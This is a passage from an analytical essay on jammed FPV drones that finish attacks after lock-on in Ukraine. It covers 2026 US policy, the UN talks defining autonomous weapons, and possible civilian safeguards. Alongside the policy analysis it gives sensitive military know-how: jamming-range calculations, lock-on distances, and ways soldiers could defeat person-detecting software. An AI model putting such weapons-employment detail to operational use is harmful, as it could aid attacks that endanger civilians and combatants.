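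The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text as the latest, and it is unclear whether a new one has taken effect. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treats the update as pending and expresses doubt that the present categories are precise enough for different kinds of target groups. For a lost link, shorter testing might matter more than new definitions,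 because developers would find out in testing what a jammed drone does.

### Which drones does the UN definition cover?

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and they decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on "elements" of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS.

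The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, covered any combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It included weapons for which a person had set the target's parameters beforehand. UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office, lists several further drafts before the final report. The experts adopted that report by consensus after midnight, though the adoption is dated 4 September 2026.

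The text that emerged excludes a weapon when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack themselves determine the specific target or specific group of targets, an exception that matters a great deal for FPV drones. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record on the last day that the group meant this to cover someone who picks out a particular enemy formation, but not someone who names only a category or class and leaves the system to find the objects in it.

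On that reading, an operator-locked drone is probably outside the definition, because the pilot saw and chose the truck and the software only carried out the last of the three tasks. The classification is the same whether the link then held until impact or failed immediately.

The Zaporizhzhia drone probably falls within the definition of an autonomous weapon. According to the Ukrainian investigators, its software searched for a class of object, and no person had marked a particular object as the target. Russia could reply that its planners knew about the station and its propane tank, and so had determined the specific target. That reply would be more convincing if the drone could attack only that tank. If it would have attacked any tank it found, including one elsewhere after straying off course, the software selected the target.

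The reported test near Chasiv Yar is harder to classify. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who says the drones were his, described an order to kill everything in an area. That order describes a category of targets, so it is covered. But a commander who had watched a particular platoon dig in there might argue that he had determined a specific group, even though the drones would choose which soldier to hit. Bangladesh objected to the phrase for this reason and preferred "a group of specific targets", which would require a person to have chosen every member. The Chair refused because the word "group" would then add nothing.

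The definition also depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. China had wanted it to cover only weapons designed primarily to kill people. In den Bosch responded with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, which was built to shoot down aircraft but proved excellent against tanks. Capability matters for drones whose software can both follow a target marked by the pilot and find vehicles without a mark. Such a drone seems to fall inside the definition on sorties where the software chooses the target and outside it where the pilot does, although the hardware is the same.

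### An argument about the moment of engagement

Several states recognized that an operator's choice of target can become outdated. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the start of the final session, records Ireland's warning that the exception was a loophole. The longer a system operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's assessment of the target becomes. This problem arises when a pilot approves a car on an empty road as a target and then loses the link for 90 seconds.

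Brazil proposed a remedy, which the Chair adapted so that a weapon would fall outside the definition only if people determined the target "and the moment of engagement". Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text. Türkiye opposed it because the definition would now cover fire-and-forget weapons and loitering munitions, which determine when they strike. Singapore pointed out that nobody can fix the exact time of impact for a missile or torpedo chasing a moving target. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, which Brazil, France and Ukraine also preferred. South Korea thought people could only anticipate even the circumstances, given how much moves on a battlefield.

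When the Chair explained the agreed paragraph on 4 September, he mentioned neither phrase. If the exception depends only on the choice of target, a locked-on drone stays outside the definition however long it flies unseen. If it also depends on the circumstances, whether the drone meets the definition would vary from strike to strike. A pilot can roughly predict the circumstances of impact after locking onto a parked truck in an empty field, but not after locking onto a car driving towards a village a kilometre away.

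### Limits on time, area and type of target

The December draft listed measures that states should take to keep people in control of weapons that meet the definition. The table applies four of them to the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, assuming the Ukrainian account of it is correct.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Did the Zaporizhzhia drone meet it? | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
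| Limit the duration, area, types of target and number of engagements | Probably; it flew for some minutes to one address and could attack once | The number of engagements dropped out of the Chair's text before the final session |
| Allow timely deactivation and/or fit a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Only if it had an onboard mechanism, since it had no receiver | Pakistan still counted deactivation among the measures in the final session |
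| Stop the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person | Probably, if it looked only for the types of object in its code | France listed it among the elements missing from the final report |
| Keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects | No; a petrol station is not a military object | The restriction to military objects had gone by July |

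The limits on time and area suit a weapon that might loiter for hours, but they barely restrict one that flies for a few minutes. The words "and/or" also weaken the measure on deactivation, because a timer that destroys a stray drone satisfies it even though a timer can't respond to a child walking up to the target.

Of the four, only the restriction to military objects would clearly have ruled out the attack. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked delegates to put it back, as a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become targets only through their use, location or purpose, which can change before the weapon arrives. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A tank remains a military objective even if nobody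 has looked at it for ten minutes, so this rule would have reduced the damage done by a missing final look without requiring one, though it would not have protected people standing beside the tank.

The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat where such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ban would have outlawed Kokhanovskyy's drones, as he describes them.

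On 3 September, in the last days of the talks, the Chair also removed a paragraph under which states would not make, acquire or transfer weapons that can't comply with the law. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" and that "should" risked weakening existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also lost its references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The loss of traceability matters for a drone with no link because investigators have no operator's video to examine.

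Participants disagreed about how far the surviving measures are binding. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel called them practical tools to use where appropriate. The ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary, and added that a state could comply fairly easily because they set no maximum area or duration. Norway liked the Chair's introductory wording because it left open whether the measures were mandatory or optional.

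One broader rule in the December draft prohibited using these weapons when their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Sending a drone to blow up a gas tank on a forecourt that nobody can see might break that rule. The planners could answer that they had anticipated an explosion and judged the likely harm acceptable. The argument would then be about proportionality, as it would for any other weapon.

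### Does Ukraine forbid AI in the final stage?

In July 2026 Ukraine cleared for military use an FPV drone that completes its attack after losing the link to its operator. The defence ministry also claims a tenfold rise in successful strikes by AI-guided systems, which operate mainly in the final stage of an attack. Some reports say that Ukraine bans AI from that stage, but this can't be literally true.

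A narrower ban, on software choosing people as targets without a human decision, is more plausible. It fits the ministry's statement that a human decides on each strike, and most of the drones Ukraine is known to use, which attack targets that an operator has locked. The tests in occupied Crimea that Mykhailo Fedorov described are harder to reconcile with that statement, though they might respect the narrower ban if the drones attack only vehicles and equipment. Even if the ministry counts sending such a drone into an area as a decision to strike, that is not enough to take it out of the definition of an autonomous weapon under the Chair's reading in Geneva. Ukraine's declared policy is best understood as describing its normal practice, with exceptions it has not explained in public.

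Ukraine's delegate called the UN text a safe landing ground and said there was nothing left to say. He did not try to narrow the text to protect these tests. He saw no need to define "lethal" force, because the law of armed conflict also leaves the meaning of "violence" and "collateral damage" to common sense.

### The November decision

The September elements are not a treaty, and the Convention's parties were to decide the next step at their Review Conference in November. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. After the September session the count was 70, more than half of the 128 parties. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

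Russia set out its position at a preparatory meeting the week after the experts finished. According to the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that existing law fully covers these weapons and that there is no convincing case for new restrictions. It agreed that human control is important, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Under such a rule, Russia could argue that choosing the petrol station and loading the types of object was enough control.

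The United States praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, and asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies. Austria regretted the late deletions and argued that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the issues left unresolved in the last week. Panama proposed cutting the meetings to five days a year if they only repeated the same debate.

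The conference ended at 4.30 am on Saturday 21 November. Drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under the law of armed conflict, with the experts to report back in 2028. The decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument, so the result could be a treaty or optional guidelines. Russia had blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates negotiated informally. The United States had asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the last hours because they feared getting nothing. The ICRC, which had wanted binding rules within a year,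 said it regretted the outcome.

### How close did the texts come to a final check?

In the experts' debate on human control, Ireland proposed the most demanding wording, and Norway added to it. Norway's delegate read the Chair's draft as suggesting that a judgement made before activation was always enough, and objected that the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires reassessment as circumstances change. Norway's proposal would require people to "retain the capacity to give effect to such judgments" while the system operates, including when changed circumstances call for a new judgement.

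Singapore thought Norway's position implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway replied that it meant something more limited. If the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. Pakistan supported Norway and distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A crew may have been very careful before launch and still have no way to stop the drone. Israel took nearly the opposite view, saying that the law of armed conflict does not require a human determination for each use and that people can exercise judgement through design and mission planning.

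Even the ICRC, usually among the strictest participants in these talks, holds that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which need not mean direct control of the weapon itself. On the last day, Türkiye stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye opposes a binding treaty and had reasons to read the text narrowly, but Norway, on the other side of the argument, included almost the same disclaimer in its own proposal. Because both sides reject a requirement for constant control, the text is very unlikely to contain a duty to keep watching until impact.

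Even Norway's sentence would have done little to protect the people near most locked-on drones. It could have applied to the Zaporizhzhia Molniya. Nobody can act on a new judgement after launching a drone with no receiver, so its users would have been in breach if the law required such a judgement during the flight. An FPV drone whose pilot chose the truck is probably outside the definition, so the sentence would not have covered it.

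None of these rules requires a check for civilians immediately before impact. The American directive restricts which targets a weapon may select after it loses contact, and the UN elements cover weapons that select their own targets. France reminded the experts that a weapon outside their definition is still subject to the law of armed conflict. If a pilot's screen goes blank after lock-on, that general law is the only international law that governs the last seconds before impact.

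## What can replace a final look that jamming has removed?

The closest replacement is a link that jammers can't affect. Without one, a crew can limit its attacks to situations where little is likely to change after lock-on, or let software on the drone call off the attack. Most of these options reduce range, add expense or limit which targets a crew can attack, and some exist only as proposals.

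### Keeping the picture with a cable

A fibre-optic drone preserves both parts of the final look, because its operator can still see the target and stop the strike. A Ukrainian drone team commander with the call sign Skhid told the Kyiv Independent that these drones are especially useful for looking inside a shed or hangar, because the pilot can immediately strike any target found there. The cable also works beyond the radio horizon. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Russia stepped up its use of cable-guided Molniyas in November. The Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia in July reportedly had no antenna, so the same model can give its operator a view all the way to the target or no view at all.

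Most units fly fibre-optic drones to a range of 15 to 25 kilometres, and some crews reach 40 to 50, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). A spool weighs more than a kilogram, so the drone needs a larger frame or must carry less explosive. The cable also restricts sudden manoeuvres, as the Ukrainian manufacturer Taifun notes in *Fiber-Optic Drones*. Swerving away from a target at the last moment is such a manoeuvre, so the pilot of a fibre-optic drone may have to decide a little earlier than the pilot of a radio drone with a perfect link.

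If the cable breaks, the pilot loses both video and control. Soldiers still complain of faults in how it unwinds, and quality varies from batch to batch. A crew commander with the call sign Mukha told Ukrainska Pravda that a vehicle made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

It is hard to say how many crews have this option. In January 2026 a Ukrainian military analyst put fibre-optic drones at no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the front. Vivdych's September figure of 70 per cent covers only the National Guard. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026), the military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through central contracts in 2025 and over 92 per cent of that number again by April 2026. At that rate, deliveries would exceed a million a year, or nearly a quarter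 of Ukraine's 2025 output of FPV drones.

But Dmytro Zhluktenko, of the 413th drone regiment, says the front now uses less cable. In 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber optic* (2026), he says the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from $300 to $2,500. A complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent. Shorter spools are cheaper, and the National Guard may have bought more cable while other units bought less. Either way, many crews still depend on radio.

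### A second drone that can only watch

An overwatch drone films the target area while another drone attacks. The overwatch drone can stay high and well away from the target, so its link often keeps working when the attacking drone's link fails.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack of this kind near the occupied village of Borysivka. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones sent against a warehouse that a Russian drone team was thought to be using. A pilot called Lipa made the third attempt with a Bumblebee. His navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. After Lipa locked on, the Bumblebee lost its link on the way down and hit an outside wall. A second drone showed the explosion live, but the crew could not tell whether anyone had been hurt.

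If a farmer had walked round the corner of the warehouse during the dive, the crew might have seen him on the second drone's video, but they could not have stopped the Bumblebee. After lock-on, an overwatch drone can only record the result unless the crew has a working abort command. The overwatch drone is much more useful before lock-on, when the navigator can still tell the pilot to wait.

Some systems have an abort command. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes a lock-on module called Underdog and had supplied more than 50,000 of them by the end of 2025. In a test observed by The New York Times, the pilot locked onto a moving car, let the drone dive and took back control just before it would have hit the windscreen, then did it again. The LITAVR interceptor has a remote detonation command, described in *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works on LITAVR* (2026).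 Both functions need a working link, and nobody was jamming the field during the Underdog test.

In *Speed and Risk* (2026), a study based on visits to Ukrainian drone workshops and front-line units, Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler argue that armies must test the ability to abort instead of assuming it. They found that semi-autonomous systems behave inconsistently under interference, and that units change them in the field, sometimes just before use. A factory test may therefore be a poor guide to how a drone will behave when a crew launches it six months later. It would be more useful to switch on a jammer and measure how close the drone can get before it stops responding to an abort command.

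### Sending the abort command from nearby

The overwatch drone could also pass on the abort command. Whether a command gets through depends largely on how strong the jamming is at the drone's receiver compared with the signal. In open air, that ratio is

(jammer's power ÷ sender's power) × (distance to sender ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose an operator 10 kilometres away loses control when the drone is 250 metres from a jammer on the target. If a second drone 1 kilometre away sent the command at the same power, the link would hold until the attacking drone was 25 metres from the jammer. A small drone would probably have a weaker transmitter, and with a tenth of the power the link would fail at about 79 metres, or 2.4 seconds before impact at 120 kilometres an hour. That would be late enough in the ordinary case worked out earlier, in which a pilot has to react 2.9 seconds before impact to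 turn the drone away.

These figures assume a clear line of sight between the drones and equally good antennas, so a real link would probably do worse. The method also works better for commands than for video. The second drone's receiver is about as far from the jammer as from the attacking drone, and the jammer is usually much more powerful than a small video transmitter. But if the second drone has its own camera, the crew doesn't need the attacking drone's video and only has to get one short command through.

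Crews can already buy relay drones. Schwennesen and colleagues found a large selection on Brave1's online market and report that relays reduce video quality but keep the operator's station away from the strongest jamming. There is no public report of a Ukrainian unit keeping a relay in place specifically so that an operator can stop a drone after it has locked on.

Keeping an observation drone near the target to watch the strike would also be dangerous. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes how Russian forces systematically hunt Ukrainian drone crews, partly to reduce the number of observation drones over the front. An army losing observation drones will want to use the remaining ones to find Russian soldiers, and watching every strike would take many of them away from that work.

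### Looking along the road before lock-on

The other way to protect bystanders is to make it less likely that anything important changes while nobody is watching. A crew can do this by checking the surroundings immediately before lock-on and attacking from closer in. For a parked target, the distance it has to check in each direction is

speed of approaching traffic × time without a human view + radius of the warhead's effect

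A drone that locks on from 500 metres at 120 kilometres an hour takes 15 seconds to reach its target. If cars are driving at 50 kilometres an hour and the warhead is dangerous within 14 metres, the crew would have to check 222 metres of road in each direction for cars that could enter the danger area before impact. Locking on from 300 metres would reduce that to 139 metres. Someone on foot would have to be within 35 metres of the target to walk into the danger area in the first case, and within 27 metres in the second.

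A shorter lock-on range therefore makes the check easier and reduces the time without a human view, but it also gives the crew less time to lock on before jamming cuts the link. If a jammer cuts the link 250 metres from the target, a crew that may lock on only within 300 metres has a second and a half to do so. With a limit of 150 metres, the drone would lose its link before the pilot was allowed to lock on, so the attack would fail.

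Manufacturers are instead increasing the lock-on range. The Underdog's rose from 400 metres in early versions to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. Pilots don't have to use the full range, and the module could let commanders set a lower maximum for roads with civilian traffic. But a 2,000-metre module is useful militarily because it can lock on before the drone meets any jamming, so commanders would probably set a low maximum only where they had a strong reason.

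A moving target needs another rule, because the place of impact moves with it. A crew can measure the distance to the next inhabited place on a map and refuse to lock on if the drone might not catch the vehicle before it gets there. In the earlier example, a drone that locks on 500 metres behind a car doing 50 kilometres an hour catches it 357 metres down the road. If the driver notices the drone and speeds up to 80, the drone takes 45 seconds to catch the car, which travels a kilometre in that time. A crew that had locked on because the next village was 600 metres ahead of the car would then hit the car inside the village.

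A timer on the drone would deal with this better than an estimate made in advance. Many FPV drones have no satellite navigation, so they can't detect when they cross a boundary on a map, but any flight computer can count seconds. If the crew expects to hit the car within 26 seconds, it could set the drone to abort after 30. The timer needs no link to the pilot, and it ends only attacks that have already taken longer than the pilot expected.

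### How would anyone know that an area is empty?

Commanders could also restrict lock-on to places where no civilians remain. Much of the fighting takes place in ruined villages and fields whose residents left long ago, and the rule would hardly limit the army there.

But many people still live close to the front, for example along the lower Dnipro. The Institute for the Study of War describes a "kill zone" that extends 15 to 20 kilometres from the front line, and Russian drones hit civilians there often enough for observers to speak of a "human safari". An evacuation order shows that people were told to leave, which is much weaker evidence that an area is empty than a recent count of who stayed.

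It isn't publicly known how units on either side decide that an area is empty. They could ask local officials and aid workers which residents still collect pensions, bread or medicine, and check the answers against several days of drone footage. Chimney smoke, a tended vegetable garden or a bicycle that moves from one day to the next would suggest that somebody lives there.

Footage can show that people are present more reliably than it can show that nobody is there. Watling describes how Russian soldiers infiltrate in groups of two to five and hold thermal sheeting away from their bodies to hide their heat. Ukrainian crews search hard for them and still miss some. They could just as easily miss an elderly couple who hide in a cellar for most of the day because of the drones. Somebody may also come back to a village to feed a dog or fetch documents, so any finding that it is empty should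 be dated, and one from last month is of little use.

The effect of an area limit also depends heavily on who chooses the target. If a pilot still picks out each vehicle, the limit narrows the pilot's options. When the machine selects the target, the limit can replace the human choice of target entirely. Craig S. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, describes this as a decision that anything the machine identifies inside a box may be attacked. Any mistake about whether the area is empty then affects everyone in it.

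A Kyiv Independent journalist sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let its long-range drones choose their own targets, because the drones spend too much time over Russian cities. This is a judgement, not a published rule, but it follows the same reasoning about where people are.

### Software that stops for people

Software on the drone can keep checking the target area after jamming cuts off the operator's video. A detector could look for people near the target and turn the drone away if it found any.

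The software could also react later than a pilot, when the picture is better. If it needs a tenth of a second to process an image, adding the earlier figures for the motors and a 14-metre swerve brings the total to about 1.8 seconds, or 61 metres. At that distance, a person is about 9 pixels tall in the image from the 640-pixel camera with the 90-degree lens, just above the rough threshold for recognition. A pilot in the ordinary case has to decide at 96 metres, when the same person is less than 6 pixels tall.

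But many of the people near a military target are soldiers. In an example with invented figures, drones attack 100 military vehicles. Soldiers are standing near 40 of the vehicles, only civilians are near 5, and nobody is near the other 55. The detector picks up people 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the attacks where nobody is there.

| Who is near the vehicle | Attacks | Attacks called off | Attacks continued |
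|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Only civilians | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Nobody | 55 | About 3 | About 52 |
| Total | 100 | About 39 | About 61 |

The detector would protect civilians in four of the five cases. But about 35 of the 39 cancelled attacks would have endangered no civilian, and 32 of those cancellations would have spared enemy soldiers. No commander would accept this on the front line. A more accurate detector wouldn't help much, because it still couldn't tell civilians from soldiers. At 100 per cent accuracy, it would call off 45 attacks, 40 of them because of soldiers.

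The rule makes more sense when the crew knows that no soldiers are near the target. If an overwatch drone has shown a loaded truck alone beside a road, a person who appears after lock-on is more likely to be a passer-by. The pilot could switch the detector on for that attack and leave it off for an assault on a trench.

It also matters if recognition software fails to detect a person. Jules Hurst, in a collection from the Modern War Institute, writes that such software is reliable only in conditions like those it was trained on. He cites a Google system that identified vehicles easily until they were turned on their side. A detector trained on people standing in summer fields might miss somebody lying in snow. Hurst argues that recognition software should not run unsupervised unless its mistakes do little harm or can be undone, or an operator can limit the risk.

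A detector that can only stop attacks comes much closer to meeting that condition than one that chooses targets. If it misses somebody, the drone continues an attack it would have made anyway, and a false alarm wastes a drone and a chance to attack. It could still make matters worse if crews came to trust it and locked onto vehicles on busy roads that they would otherwise have left alone. Soldiers could also learn to exploit it. If a drone breaks off when it detects a person, they may be able to protect a truck better by putting a shop mannequin beside it than by using a jammer.

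Restricting the types of target is simpler. Software could lock only onto objects that it recognises as, say, tanks or howitzers. At the NORDA test, the pilot turned the drone's camera towards the van he was sitting in, and the software briefly offered the van as a target. A module with a strict list of target types would not have done so. But both armies move soldiers and ammunition in ordinary vans and pickups, so the list would also exclude a large share of the vehicles that crews want to hit. It also wouldn't protect a person standing next to a tank.

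### Giving up when the link fails

The most direct rule would require a drone to abandon its attack whenever it loses its link, so that it never hits a target no person is watching. The drone could climb, fly to an empty field and come down there, or it could disarm its charge.

But automatic lock-on exists mainly so that drones can finish their attacks after losing the link. If a drone always broke off the attack when the link dropped, a soldier with a jammer could protect a truck almost as well as against a drone without lock-on. Where jamming is heavy, most drones would turn away. The module would still help pilots hit moving vehicles, but it would no longer do what most units bought it to do.

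The rule would also encourage abuse if it applied only near civilians. Soldiers who knew that drones broke off attacks near villages when jammed would have a reason to park there and switch on a jammer. An army that ignored its duties under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I would gain from the other side's restraint.

A less drastic rule could depend on why the link failed. Background noise stays low when a drone loses its signal behind a hill, but rises when it flies towards a jammer. Recent versions of MILELRS, a widely used Ukrainian control system for drones, show live statistics on interference, according to Schwennesen and colleagues, so the equipment can presumably detect the difference. A drone that lost its link behind a hill could climb until the pilot had a picture again and then make a second approach. This would use more battery power and might lose the element of surprise,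 but it wouldn't give the enemy another reason to jam.

Crews could also choose before each flight whether the drone should continue or abort its attack if it loses its link. It might continue against a trench in an evacuated field, for example, but abort against a van near a bus stop. No Ukrainian manufacturer is publicly known to offer this choice, although the software would be much simpler than the tracker. The UN draft's measure on deactivation or self-destruction was a similar idea, but it would have applied only to weapons that select their own targets.

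A drone's behaviour after it aborts an attack needs as much thought as the decision to abort. Disarming the charge takes almost no time and spares people near the target from the explosion, but the drone may still hit somebody, and the enemy or a child could find its explosives and working guidance module.

### A recording that survives the strike

An onboard recording could show whether the tracker stayed on the right vehicle and who was beside it, but only after the attack, too late to save anyone. The pilot's video can't show this if it ended at lock-on.

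Storing video of the final approach is not the obstacle. Russian drones that fly in groups reportedly carry a drive of more than 100 gigabytes, according to the Institute for the Study of War. At 10 megabits a second, a reasonable rate for high-definition video, 100 gigabytes would hold about 22 hours of footage. The 15 seconds after lock-on would take up less than 20 megabytes.

A recording stored on the drone is hard to recover because the drive is centimetres from the warhead. Wreckage in Ukraine shows that some computers survive, but usually because the charge failed or the drone came down early, so the recordings most likely to survive are those of failed attacks. A hardened case would help but would add weight. Even a surviving drive normally lands on the enemy's side of the front, where the army that launched the drone can't recover it. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its onboard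 software to stop Russia from copying it. If developers encrypt the recordings too, an investigator who finds one will need the attacker's help to read it.

The crew's own equipment could keep a more modest record: the last picture before lock-on, the box that the pilot accepted, the time, and the moment when the link failed. An overwatch drone could film the rest and send the footage to Vezha, Ukraine's existing system for streaming and analysing battlefield video. Without a drone overhead, a crew can look only afterwards. According to AvBrief, the company behind the reported 2024 test near Chasiv Yar sent piloted drones to the area after the attack and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. That showed the result, but not what the software had recognised or whether anyone had tried to surrender.

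An army also has to use the records it keeps. Schwennesen and colleagues found that reviews after attacks lag well behind the changes units make to their drones. If nobody compares the recordings, an army won't notice that a tracker often jumps from one white van to another.

### A van on a road with occasional traffic

The safeguards work differently when combined. In the earlier example, soldiers have loaded a van with ammunition, parked it at the roadside and left the area. A jammer on the van cuts radio links within 250 metres, and a civilian car passes about every two minutes at 50 kilometres an hour. The attacking drone flies at 120 kilometres an hour, and its warhead is dangerous within 14 metres.

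With the first combination, the pilot locks on from 500 metres without checking the road, and an overwatch drone films the attack. As calculated earlier, there is about a 1 in 60 chance that a car is within 14 metres at impact. The overwatch drone would record any civilians being killed, but it doesn't change that chance, because the crew can't act on what it shows.

With the second combination, the pilot may lock on only from 300 metres or less, after the navigator has used the overwatch drone to check 139 metres of road in each direction. A timer ends the attack after ten seconds. A car would be in the way on about one approach in eleven, and it would be gone within 11 seconds. Once the navigator reports that the road is clear, no car already on it can reach the van in time at 50 kilometres an hour. A car doing 90 could, because it covers 225 metres in the nine seconds before impact, so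 a careful crew would check further. Somebody could also come out of a gate that the navigator had not noticed. If the van drives off, the timer keeps the drone from following it far.

This check would still be practical on a busier road. With a car every ten seconds, the road would be clear about a third of the time, and the drone would wait an average of about nine seconds, which it could do outside the jammer's range. If it had to lock on from 500 metres, the average wait would be about 28 seconds.

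In the third combination, the crew uses a fibre-optic drone and keeps the overwatch drone. Jamming does not affect the fibre-optic link, so the pilot can break off until about three seconds before impact. A car could arrive too late for the pilot to react only if it was within roughly 55 metres of the van at that moment, or within about 90 metres if it was doing 90 kilometres an hour. The attacking drone's camera then shows about 95 metres of road on each side of the van, so even the faster car would be in the picture, though the pilot would still have to notice it. If the pilot breaks off, the cable may tangle as the drone turns, and the crew may lose the drone.

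Most of the improvement comes with the second combination. The only new hardware it needs is an overwatch drone, which many crews already fly with. The third combination deals better with surprises, such as a child running out of a gate. An automatic detector could do part of the same job on a radio drone, since no soldiers are near the van to trigger the detector.

### The safeguards compared

The table compares the safeguards one at a time. "Partly" means the equipment or practice exists, but there is no public report of units using it systematically to protect civilians.

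| Safeguard | What it offers | Main cost | How it fares under jamming | In reported use in Ukraine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone | View and control until impact | Price, weight, range, snagging | Unaffected, but the cable can break | Yes |
| Overwatch drone | A view of the surroundings | A second drone and its crew | Works if its own link survives; can't stop the attack | Yes |
| Override after lock-on | Control while the link holds | Very little | Fails with the link | Yes |
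| Abort command from a nearby drone | Control until much closer to the target | A drone near the target | Fails only close to the jammer, on paper | Partly; relays are on sale |
| Maximum lock-on range | Less time without a human view | Targets with strong jammers | The jammer may prevent lock-on | Proposal |
| Timer | An end to long chases | Some missed vehicles | Unaffected | Proposal |
| Search of the surroundings before lock-on | A recent picture of who is nearby | Seconds of delay | Needs video until lock-on | Partly; crews check the target |
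| No lock-on near inhabited places | Fewer people at risk | Targets near homes | Unaffected, but depends on recent information | Proposal |
| Abort when people appear | A check after the link fails | False alarms; spares soldiers too | Unaffected | Proposal |
| Restricted target types | Fewer attacks on civilian vehicles | Vans and cars in military use | Unaffected | Partly; software can recognise types |
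| Abandoning the attack on a lost link | No unwatched strikes | Most of the benefit of lock-on | The jammer stops the attack | Proposal |
| Onboard recording | Evidence after the strike | Weight, if it is to survive | Unaffected, but the explosion may destroy it | Partly; some drones carry storage |

### What restraint costs soldiers

Soldiers have a serious objection to all of this. The van in the example is carrying ammunition, and if the drone turns away, somebody may fire that ammunition at Ukrainian troops an hour later. The crew also has to launch again while Russian forces are looking for them. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS found broad agreement among Ukrainian officers that taking people out of direct combat is a matter of national survival. A Ukrainian drone officer told Watling that the Russians have the easier task because they aim only to kill, while his own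 side must also save its people.

Even keeping the link open can put soldiers at risk. Ukrainian units sometimes switch off their own jammers so that friendly drones can fly past. Soldiers told Schwennesen and colleagues that this exposed them to more Russian attacks. The researchers argue that a threat to a country's existence affects which precautions are feasible.

The strength of the objection depends on the safeguard. If guided drones hit 75 per cent of the time, as their makers suggest, a crew needs about 1.3 launches for each hit. A safeguard that stops one attack in five raises that to about 1.7, and the detector in the earlier example, which stops 39 attacks in 100, raises it to about 2.2. The extra launches are a burden, but crews without guidance used to send eight or nine drones at a target. But where jamming is heavy, abandoning every attack when the link is lost would remove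 nearly all the benefit of guidance.

Commanders also don't need the same safeguards everywhere. A crew attacking a trench in an empty field doesn't need to search for traffic. Smith points out that a mistake near an inhabited village would mostly kill Ukrainians, and this is true on both sides of the front line. Ukraine's army therefore has its own reason to accept some delay there. This reason is much weaker for Russian crews, and it doesn't apply to Ukrainian strikes inside Russia.

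A safeguard can also increase the danger to people living nearby, for example if a crew that is forbidden to use a locked-on drone against the van calls in artillery instead. Rules for drones therefore have to account for what the crew would do otherwise. Searching the road and setting a timer are the least likely to push a crew towards a worse weapon, because they usually delay the attack by seconds or end a chase that has already gone wrong.
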